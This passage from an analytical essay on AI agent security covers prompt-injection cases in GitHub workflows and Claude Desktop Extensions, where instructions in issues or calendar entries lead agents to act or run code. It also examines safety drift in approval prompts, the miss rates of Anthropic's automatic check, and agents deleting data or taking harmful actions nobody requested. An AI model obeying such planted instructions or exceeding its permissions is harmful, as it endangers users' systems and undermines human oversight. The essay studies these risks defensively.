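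Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published the finding on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The registry's overview page showed no active credentials, so the replacement appeared to have worked. According to Snyk's timeline, Cline replaced credentials again on 11 February after a report that some might still be valid.

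On 17 February, somebody used the surviving credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours. It contained no malicious code, and Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected, but whoever published it could have included malicious code. Cline now publishes to npm through a system that confirms the identity of the release job, so it no longer needs a stored credential.

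Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for similar weaknesses across GitHub. They collected 13,392 workflows that used AI components and wrote a program to trace whether an outsider's text could reach a model and then affect what the workflow did. The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged 496 exploitable. In 429 cases, the text came from an issue. In 419 cases, the model did not need to act itself, because an ordinary script acted on the text it returned.

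GitHub calls the reusable components in a workflow "actions". Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-related actions and found that only 21 had a setting that controls who can trigger them. The table compares five widely used actions. The percentages are approximate, calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

| Action | Can restrict who triggers it | Workflows found | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
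|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Run Gemini CLI (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two Anthropic actions make the most useful comparison because both run Claude Code and only one has the restriction, but people may choose them for different jobs. A workflow that uses an unrestricted action is exposed only if it also gives the model text from strangers and lets the model's answer change something. Five other widely used actions have no restriction, and together they account for 888 workflows but at most 13 confirmed cases.

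### The Model Context Protocol beyond the local machine

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a calendar or running a command, and the user's AI application calls them. Early servers mostly ran on the user's own machine, where the application started them. In that setup, it is fairly safe to assume that the caller is the user. Other people may be able to reach a server on the internet, so it has to check who is calling.

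The protocol added rules for this in stages. Its first specification, dated 5 November 2024, already allowed connections over the web, but it left authorisation out of the core protocol and let applications and servers agree on their own methods. The version of 26 March 2025 added an optional framework based on OAuth, a common standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. The version of 18 June 2025 required applications to state which server a credential was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain one that worked elsewhere. The version of 25 November 2025 added a way for servers to request further permissions as a task needed them.

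For about five months, people could build remote servers under a standard that had no common way to check who was calling. Later versions addressed this, but a valid credential still doesn't show whether the user wanted a call or the model made it because of something it had read.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that users of Anthropic's desktop application can install with one click. LayerX, a browser security company, pointed out in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that the extensions run with the user's full privileges and outside any sandbox. Its researchers connected Claude to a calendar and to an extension that can run code, then asked it to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude followed instructions in a calendar entry and ran code on the machine. LayerX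 gave the flaw the maximum severity score and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the MCP integration as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment, with servers that users choose and grant permissions to. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution with these extensions as with any other third-party software.

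LayerX considers the user's consent insufficient. It argues in its report that calendar data should pass automatically to a tool that runs code only if the user has explicitly agreed to this at least once. Roy Paz, the researcher who led the work, complained that AI companies encourage people to give their tools deep access but don't consider themselves responsible when something goes wrong. He called for a shared responsibility model that defines who must secure each part.

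The two descriptions of the attack are compatible. LayerX calls it "zero-click" because a user who has switched off prompts for a tool will see none during the attack. The disagreement is over what the user's earlier permission covered. Someone who allows one extension to read a calendar and another to run code has agreed to each, but may never have considered that the calendar could determine what code runs.

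Anthropic's position is reasonable for software the user has chosen to trust, and no developer can vet every combination. It is weaker for the calendar, because other people can often add entries by sending invitations. The "user's own environment" therefore contains text from outside, even though every program runs locally. Anthropic also distributes the extensions with one-click installation, which makes the integration easy for non-programmers to use and fits badly with calling it a development tool.

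Anthropic has accepted other reports about extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* describes how Koi Security had earlier found flaws, confirmed as high severity, in three of the company's official extensions. The flaw LayerX reported comes instead from the way Claude combines extensions, so no single extension's author could fix it.

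### Testing the explanations

All these tools work as well outside their intended setting as inside it. Redis responds as quickly to requests from strangers as to those from colleagues, and an agent will sort anyone's issues. If a tool stopped working when its assumptions failed, people would notice, though they might still look for a workaround. In *Database security and defaults*, Ayende, who develops the database RavenDB, quotes a user who found that a database "did not work" when limited to local connections but worked when opened to all connections. Ayende concludes that users will actively fight protective measures. RavenDB therefore refuses to start in production without authentication unless the owner overrides the check, which Ayende hopes will make people think. The ease of moving a tool helps explain how people can repurpose it, but not why only some of them do, since the tool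 is just as easy to move for those who don't.

The best-supported cause is that developers write an assumption down without enforcing it. Redis's documentation stated its trust model plainly, but people exposed thousands of servers anyway. For agents, Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to a model and on to some effect. A check built into the action blocked the path in 335 of them, while a check added by the workflow's own author did so in only 56 (29 workflows had both). Relying on each deployer to add the missing check therefore leaves most workflows without one. Built-in checks have limits too. Cline switched off the one in the action it used because issue sorting required it to.

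Direct evidence also shows that copied guides spread unsafe settings. GitHub corrected its template for summarising issues in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows using the old version. More than 100 workflows had adopted an unsafe example from Google or a close variant of it. Google corrected the example after the researchers reported it, but correcting an original doesn't change the copies, and people who copy a working file have no particular reason to return to its source. The evidence for databases is thinner, but Rapid7 traced many insecure servers to one cloud provider, which suggests that a single set-up can spread in a similar way.

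Developers themselves promoted the wider use of agents. GitHub advertised AI components for reading strangers' issues, Anthropic and Google published examples for the same purpose, and Anthropic offers its extensions in a marketplace. Many deployers were therefore following instructions rather than ignoring them. But people also repurpose tools without such encouragement. Redis's creator publicly warned against exposing it to the internet, and people did so anyway.

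The person who changes a deployment has plausibly often never read its threat model. The reports that annoyed antirez came from people who had apparently missed or disregarded Redis's security page. Someone who copies an example in which a comment describes a setting as required may never open the page that calls it risky. But none of these studies asked deployers what they had read, and ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI had set its own action to accept all users in one of its own projects, and RyotaK found the risky option in use in an Anthropic project. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security firm Novee also found flaws in all three companies' own projects, which were running the companies' default configurations. The staff who set up these workflows may not have written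 the documentation, but they worked for the same company as those who did.

The remaining explanation is that the benefit comes immediately, while the harm comes later or falls on someone else. The Cline case fits this well. The agent could start sorting issues in December, and the unauthorised release came in February. Cline's users, who had no say in how it handled its issues, received the unwanted software. Cline also left a private report unanswered for 39 days, then fixed the problem in half an hour once it was public. That suggests the delay was due to a lack of attention rather than the difficulty of the fix, though the post-mortem doesn't explain it. Without evidence of what deployers actually weighed, this explanation is only plausible.

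Maintainers may also find the danger hard to see. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the first study to measure hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, finds that such text most often comes from projects steering their own agents. The hidden text that maintainers come across is therefore usually harmless, and they may run an open workflow for a long time without encountering an attack.

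## Safety drift: how precautions weaken while nothing goes wrong

A maintainer who runs an open workflow for months without an attack comes to trust it, just as the solicitor came to trust an assistant that had drafted hundreds of good replies. Accident researchers described this kind of safety drift long before AI agents existed, and explained how careful people take part in it. The drift makes it hard for anyone who runs an agent to tell whether a precaution that people have stopped observing was protecting them or doing nothing.

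### Standards that move in small steps

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. An O-ring, a seal in one of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had failed. The press blamed managers who had supposedly known the danger and broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan (2024) recounts in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that NASA's records contradicted this account.

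The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a flight in 1981 damaged one, they looked for the cause, believed they had fixed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight had no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When damage recurred, tests indicated that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed, so they accepted the risk again. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, and each decision seemed routine at the time. Vaughan, a sociologist, calls this the normalization of deviance. By her account, the engineers saw evidence that the design was not performing as predicted and reinterpreted it as acceptable in their official analyses.

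NASA's elaborate review process, in which new people criticised the engineering analysis at each of four levels, did not stop the drift. The engineers fixed the problems raised at each level, so their original judgement reached the next level with more data to support it. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Some of their own charts contradicted that limit, and NASA managers challenged it. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers. Vaughan concludes that the participants followed all the rules and, in doing so, accepted the deviation again.

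Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly in its tail wore out for lack of grease. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the written standard itself had changed to allow longer intervals between lubrications.

| Date | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
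| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, but the last interval was at least seven times the first. The final step replaced the flight-hour limit with an eight-month limit, so the hours allowed depended on how much the airline flew. Committees that included the manufacturer, the airlines and the regulator shaped these standards. Mechanics measured the wear on the screw assembly from time to time but were not required to record the results, so nobody could see a trend.

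Dekker, a safety researcher, calls this "drift into failure", the slow movement of operations towards the limits of safety. An auditor who compared practice with the rules would have found little wrong at NASA, where the engineers followed the review process, and would have accepted a 2,000-hour interval at Alaska Airlines, because the rules permitted it by then. To notice the drift, the auditor would have needed to know the original standard and the reasons for it.

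### Pressure, and precautions that hide each other's failure

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why small steps, which could go in either direction, tend towards danger. He describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries, beyond which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers ask for efficiency to keep the business from failing, and people find easier ways to do their jobs to keep the workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to move work closer to the safety boundary. A safety campaign can push back, but only for as long as somebody keeps it going.

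Rasmussen also explains why people don't notice themselves approaching the boundary. Hazardous systems usually have several precautions, so an accident requires more than one to fail. If somebody drops one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on which shortcuts others have already taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different departments had made decisions about its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability.

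The solicitor's firm had the same problem on a smaller scale. The missing filter did no visible harm while the solicitor still read every draft. By July, her reading was the last check on what a stranger's email could make the assistant send, but she had seen only a long run of good drafts.

Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines a failure between groups, the shooting down of two US Army helicopters by two US Air Force fighters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. All 26 people on board the helicopters died. The same American radar aircraft controlled both flights. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years of work. Snook attributes the accident partly to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the procedures to its own work, and the adaptations cause no trouble while the units operate mostly apart. When they have to act together,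 each still expects the others to follow the written procedures.

The four accounts overlap, and Dekker draws directly on Vaughan and Rasmussen, but they identify different causes. Vaughan points to a belief that a group develops together and that its official analyses support. The pressures Rasmussen describes act on individuals and require no shared belief, so they would affect new staff as much as existing staff. In Snook's account, practices that work well locally fail when they interact. Dekker adds that the committees and regulators meant to prevent accidents can contribute to them, since every approval makes the next small extension look normal.

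These differences affect the remedy. Suppose a company's programmers approve their coding agent's commands without reading them. If they have all concluded that the approval prompts are noise, it may help to bring in an outsider who can disagree. If each of them is simply short of time, an outsider's warning will wear off, and the company would do better to change the work. If they assume that the security team restricts what the agent can reach, while the security team assumes that they read the prompts, the two groups need to talk.

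### What a clean record shows

Dekker describes an imbalance in the feedback people receive. A shortcut immediately saves time or money, which they can measure. The reduction in safety is much harder to measure, and when nothing goes wrong, that looks like evidence that there was none.

Suppose each use of a shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without harm is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for 100 uses. If the shortcut were completely safe, the chance would be 100%, so 100 clean uses are only weak evidence of safety. Somebody who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that the shortcut is safe from 50% to only about 52%. The chance of a clean record would fall below 5% only after about 3,000 uses. The solicitor had approved about 600 drafts, so with a risk of 1 in 1,000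 per draft, she would have had a 55% chance of a clean record.

A clean record does rule out frequent harm. If the shortcut had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong each time, a run of 100 uses would be entirely clean less than once in 30,000 runs. People trust experience because it is a good guide to common problems, but it is a poor guide to rare ones.

A rare harm can still outweigh the time a shortcut saves. If each use saves one minute but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wasting 100 hours of work, the expected loss is six minutes per use. Word of mouth doesn't correct the mistake. If fifty people each take the shortcut 100 times, they should expect about five incidents in total, but about 45 of the people will have seen none and can honestly recommend it.

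Assuming a constant, independent risk also makes agents look safer than their record justifies. The risk of prompt injection depends on whether anyone is attempting it, so a year without an attack may show only that nobody had yet taken an interest. A new model or tool also changes the risk, so the old record no longer describes the current system.

### The same argument about AI products

Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies Vaughan's idea to the AI industry. Rehberger uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Models don't follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can influence them, so other software should check their output before it has any effect. Rehberger argues that most unchecked output causes no trouble, and companies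 take the lack of a successful attack as evidence of security. Shortcuts introduced as temporary measures become the new baseline, and eventually people forget why the precautions existed. Competition to release products first adds to the pressure to take shortcuts.

The mechanism is plausible, and the calculation above supports part of it, but the evidence that it is happening is weaker. Rehberger points to vendors that promote agents while warning that the same agents might compromise the user's system, and to agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. These cases show that some products have too little protection, but showing drift would require measuring the same precaution at two different times.

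Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends the essay and worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic harm. Willison describes normalization as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols until the habit becomes part of their culture. That is looser than Vaughan's account, in which the engineers tested, documented and reviewed each step. A company that looks only for people ignoring its protocols would therefore miss a precaution that it had relaxed through its own approval process.

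### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code offers a better test because Anthropic has published measurements of how people use one of its precautions. Until August 2026, the agent by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. A programmer might answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

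Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

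Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

The rise in automatic approval fits safety drift, but it also has other explanations. Anthropic notes that the product asked for manual approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so users in the most experienced group, who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more relaxed about approval than others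 from the start.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of safety monitoring. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An attentive user might interrupt for any of these reasons and still miss a dangerous command. Anthropic also reports the rates of interruption and automatic approval separately, so it is unclear whether people interrupt as often in sessions where they have turned approvals off. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

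The same study also found that, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off, and many users have stored rules that automatically allow broad classes of commands.

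People could approve 97% of commands and still be reading them carefully. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reader will approve nearly all of them, and the 3% that people refuse may be the right ones to refuse. The figure for plans suggests that users still exercise judgement when they have a real choice to make, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Finding out whether the prompts work would require observing how people respond to dangerous commands.

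### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

For a study, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

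Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, an automatic check in which a separate model reviews an agent's more consequential actions before they run. According to the company's article on its design, the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent's justifications and any planted text from directly influencing the check's decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

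The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
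| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by less than one percentage point. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. People asked to approve every step are therefore a poor backup for the check when they have as many prompts to answer as these testers had, though they might do better with fewer.

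The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to a direct observation of a precaution weakening while nothing goes wrong. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have reached the fiftieth prompt more often, which would exaggerate the decline.

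The low starting point matters at least as much as the decline. About 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or they may not have recognised the commands as dangerous. If they didn't recognise the danger, the prompt would never have protected them much, and drift could have weakened that protection only slightly.

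Another limitation of the experiment is that the testers were not working on their own code. Programmers might read more carefully when a command could delete a month of their own work, so the refusal rate of 13.6% may not reflect what ordinary users do.

Anthropic's data from real sessions agree with the experiment but also have weaknesses. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, so manual approval would look worse than it is if they kept it for their riskiest work.

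### Abandoned or replaced

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans used the automatic check by default, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

One can see this as the final step in abandoning a precaution. Users had been approving without reading, and many had turned the prompts off, so Anthropic changed the official setting to match their behaviour. Alaska Airlines extended its lubrication interval in a similar way, with committees approving each extension. Rasmussen's pressure towards efficiency is also present. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, and it sells a product that becomes more useful when it can run for hours without stopping. Anthropic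 also designed the check, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided that the results were good enough.

The change can also be seen as replacing a precaution that had already stopped working. For the quarter of sessions that began with prompts switched off, the realistic alternative to an automatic check was no check. Anthropic also tested the automatic check on the same commands as the people it was replacing, whereas nobody at Alaska Airlines kept the measurements that would have shown how the longer intervals affected the screw.

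The evidence favours the second reading for typical users of Claude Code. In the experiment, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. An agent that works for longer has more opportunities to do harm, but it would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the check's advantage. Even if real programmers are several times more careful than the testers were, the check would still let through fewer dangerous commands than they would.

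For someone who reads every command, the change may be a loss. In its article on the design, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for such users, because an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to systems in use. A careful user can restore the prompts, but first has to notice that the default has changed. An update that Anthropic has reviewed can therefore still be drift for a deployer. If a company's threat model assumes that a person approves every command, that assumption becomes false when new sessions no longer require approval.

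The October extension has less published support. Anthropic says the data in its article are specific to Claude Code. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it and can often undo a bad edit, but nobody can recall an email already sent to a client. Anthropic warned in its February study that software is unusually easy to supervise. The company says it used the findings to strengthen the check across all its products, which is a reason to expect some benefit elsewhere but doesn't measure it.

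Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison is particularly concerned about prompt injection, which Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the check. That is a strong result for the models and the check together, but weak evidence about the check alone. With approval prompts and the check both switched off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the check had almost nothing left to stop.

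Willison proposes running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone triggered them the wrong way. Such limits would also help with the 110 commands in the experiment that neither the tester nor the check stopped. Because the limits don't depend on anyone's attention, a long period without incidents doesn't weaken them directly, although people may still loosen them for convenience.

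### Hindsight, and precautions nobody needed

Critics object that drift theories can be made to fit any accident after the fact, and so don't explain why a particular accident happened. Long (2025), in *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, complains that people count an uneventful period as success until something goes wrong, then decide that the organisation must have been drifting.

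The theorists partly concede the point. Vaughan says the direction of the O-ring decisions was visible only in retrospect, and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, describes a slide into disaster as "easy to see and depict in retrospect". The Alaska Airlines case also starts with a crash and works backwards. A fairer test would count how many of all the airlines that lengthened the same maintenance interval had no accident.

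Vaughan tried to answer this objection by studying an organisation that did not fail. Like NASA, American air traffic control was short of government money and had to adapt its rules to local conditions. When a merger of two radar facilities near Boston caused trouble, the controllers argued openly with managers and with each other, redesigned the room and changed how they divided the airspace. Vaughan attributes the better outcome partly to this open disagreement, in which controllers had a legal right to influence new technology. The comparison shows that scarcity and local adaptation don't always end in disaster, but it involves only two organisations, and aeroplanes are much more standardised than the shuttle was.

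The experiment with planted commands avoids the problem of hindsight because Anthropic measured how well the precaution worked while nothing was going wrong, instead of looking for causes after an accident. The experiment could have shown that people caught most of the dangerous commands.

The other objection is that people who drop a needless precaution are learning. Rasmussen would largely agree. He observes that people almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by following the rules. He adds that operators' departures from formal rules are often rational. He also warns that excessive safety margins tend to deteriorate in unpredictable ways, and recommends showing people where the real boundary is so they can work safely near it.

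The Alaska Airlines case contains both kinds of relaxation. The manufacturer recommended checking the screw assembly for wear every 3,600 flight hours. In 1985 the airline's maintenance schedule would have required a check every 2,500 hours, so the airline could have lengthened the interval by 1,100 hours and still followed the recommendation. Instead it lengthened the interval to 5,000 hours, and by 1996 to about 9,550.

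Nobody has published where that boundary lies for approval prompts. People who have learned which commands are safe should approve those more quickly but stay strict about dangerous ones, whereas people who are drifting should approve more of both. Researchers could follow the same users from their first sessions to their 750th and occasionally show them a planted command, as Anthropic did with its testers. If users approved more commands over time but caught as many planted ones as before, they would have learned to use their attention better, but if they caught fewer, the precaution would have weakened. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% suggests drift within a session, but there is no comparable measurement over months.

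It would also help to know how users respond to a near miss, such as an agent almost deleting the wrong database. A user who has learned something about the risk should become more careful. If the user instead takes the near miss as further proof that things turn out well, the pattern is closer to that of the O-rings, where each flight that survived the damage made the next one easier to approve.

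Outside researchers could do some of this work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR analysed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, with the company's rights to review their findings limited by contract. Usage records alone would not be enough, because they seldom show whether a person read a command before approving it. Planted commands would require the developer's cooperation and the users' consent. (Whether a developer that holds such data must act on it is a question about its responsibility.)

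A small deployer can run a simpler version. The solicitor's firm could have planted an obvious mistake in one draft each month, such as a confidential attachment addressed to the wrong client, and recalled the draft if she approved it. If she had caught the mistakes in February and March but missed those in May and June, the firm would have known that it could no longer rely on her approval, even though every real draft had been fine.

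## Permission accumulation: access that is granted and not withdrawn

People who tire of approval prompts can approve them without reading, or they can store an answer so that the agent stops asking. A stored answer stays in effect until someone removes it, even if the person is paying attention again the next day. Permissions accumulate when people grant them more often than they withdraw them. Access through tokens, shared folders and connected accounts accumulates in the same way, and organisations had this problem long before AI agents.

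### Least privilege over time

Security engineers judge access by the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Each program and user should have only the privileges they need to do their job. The principle is easiest to apply when somebody grants access, because they are thinking about the job then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, describe a "temporal blind spot" in least privilege, in which a grant that was minimal when a user made it can become excessive once the reason for it has gone.

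Permission accumulation differs from granting too much access at the start. Suppose an auditor needs to read last year's invoices. If an administrator gives the auditor control of the whole finance system, a check that day would reveal the mistake. If the administrator grants read access to the invoices but forgets to remove it after the audit, the same check would find nothing wrong. Granting only the access a task needs prevents the first mistake, but administrators also have to withdraw that access when the task ends.

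Withdrawing permissions can greatly reduce how many an agent accumulates. An agent that receives three new permissions a week and loses none holds 156 after a year. If each permission expires after four weeks, the agent never holds more than 12, which is the number added each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one lasts.

An annual review limits the number of grants much less than expiry does. Even if reviewers remove 90% of the grants each time, in the long run the total climbs to about 173 before each review and averages about 95 over the year. Grants can also be more dangerous in combination, as in the lethal trifecta. A careful person could check the 66 pairs formed by 12 grants in an afternoon, but 156 grants form 12,090 pairs.

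These counts treat all grants as equal. In practice, one grant that allows any command outweighs hundreds of narrow ones.

### Why people add access and rarely remove it

People who lack access they need can't work, so they complain, and an administrator has a reason to help them quickly. Surplus access causes no error message or complaint. *Multiview*, a paper on diagnosing access problems, notes that administrators may notice an excessive grant only after somebody has exploited it. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025), which draws on experience at several companies, reports that administrators change the settings by hand when the system refuses a legitimate user, while excessive permissions often go unnoticed until a review, a test attack or a real incident reveals them.

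*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) studied cases from online forums and mailing lists and found that administrators had resolved 38.1% of the problems by granting too much access. The share in everyday work may be lower, because people who ask for help in public probably have harder problems than usual. Many of the insecure settings came from trial and error, as administrators made one change after another until the user got in. The paper blames this largely on software that gives too little information about why it refused access.

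*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, a later study by Shen, Shan and Zhou, includes the 38.1% figure and tested whether better information would help. It describes a file server that refused to let a user download a video and logged only "Permission Denied". The administrator guessed at several fixes, some of which opened the server to more people. The cause was a setting that blocked files with certain names. Across five widely used server programs, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that could refuse access logged nothing by default.

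Shen and colleagues built a tool that adds the missing details to these messages, then asked 32 administrators to fix six real access problems. With the original messages, they granted too much access 27 times. With the improved messages, they did so once, and they found the cause in 64.2% less time on average. The result suggests that much over-granting comes from not knowing which permission is missing, rather than from carelessness. But better messages would not prompt administrators to remove a permission that was right when it was granted, because no message appears when the need for it ends.

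Employees change roles often enough to make permission accumulation a steady problem. Schneier on Security's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) describes research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, who recorded 1,000 role changes in three months in a business group of 3,000 people. Each change requires somebody to add access for the new role and remove access for the old one. Employees will report missing access but have no reason to notice old access that was never removed. According to the post, organisations often don't know who holds which role, and it is often unclear what information people need until they need it. It is easier to grant broad access than to work out which files each person needs.

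Johnson also worked with Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, who did field research in retail and investment banks on how firms with thousands of employees manage changing roles and review each person's access. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* draws on fieldwork in finance, health care and other businesses, and reports a mismatch between what practitioners wanted and what researchers and vendors offered. Firms may therefore leave old access in place partly because the available tools suit their work poorly.

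Oso, a company that sells access-control software, provides a much larger but less independent measurement. Its *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in online business software, and reports that 96% of the permissions go unused. On average, each worker has about 1,500 permissions and uses about 60. The figure doesn't cover cloud infrastructure, such as servers and storage. An unused permission also isn't always surplus, since a manager may need access for emergencies.

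A single measurement also can't show whether the surplus built up over time or was there from the start, which would take repeated measurements of the same accounts. A survey by CloudEagle, another vendor, addresses withdrawal more directly. It found that 48% of former staff kept credentials for months after leaving, according to TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise*. The survey is weak evidence for the exact share, but failing to remove a departed employee's access is a clear case of accumulation.

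Oso argues that agents inherit all this unused access. An employee rarely explores the 1,440 permissions they don't need, but an agent using the same account may use any that seem to help with a task. Surplus access that did little harm for years can therefore become more dangerous when an employee connects an agent, even though nobody has granted new permissions.

### Stored approvals in Claude Code

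Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let particular commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created such a rule for Bash, a program that runs shell commands. It adds that "5% allow any shell command outright" and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice".

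An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that lets an agent run Python allows almost everything. A user might write the rule just to stop the agent from asking before small calculations, but it also covers a Python program that deletes the user's files.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had an almost unlimited one. Otherwise, about half of the rule-writers did, or about 24% of active users. Either way, many people had a rule that makes most other rules unnecessary.

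The company also says "that share is growing roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks", again without making clear which share it means. If the share is already near half, it can't keep growing at that rate for much more than a year. The figures show that a growing share of users have a rule, but not how fast each user's permissions accumulate, because a user with twenty rules counts the same as a user with one.

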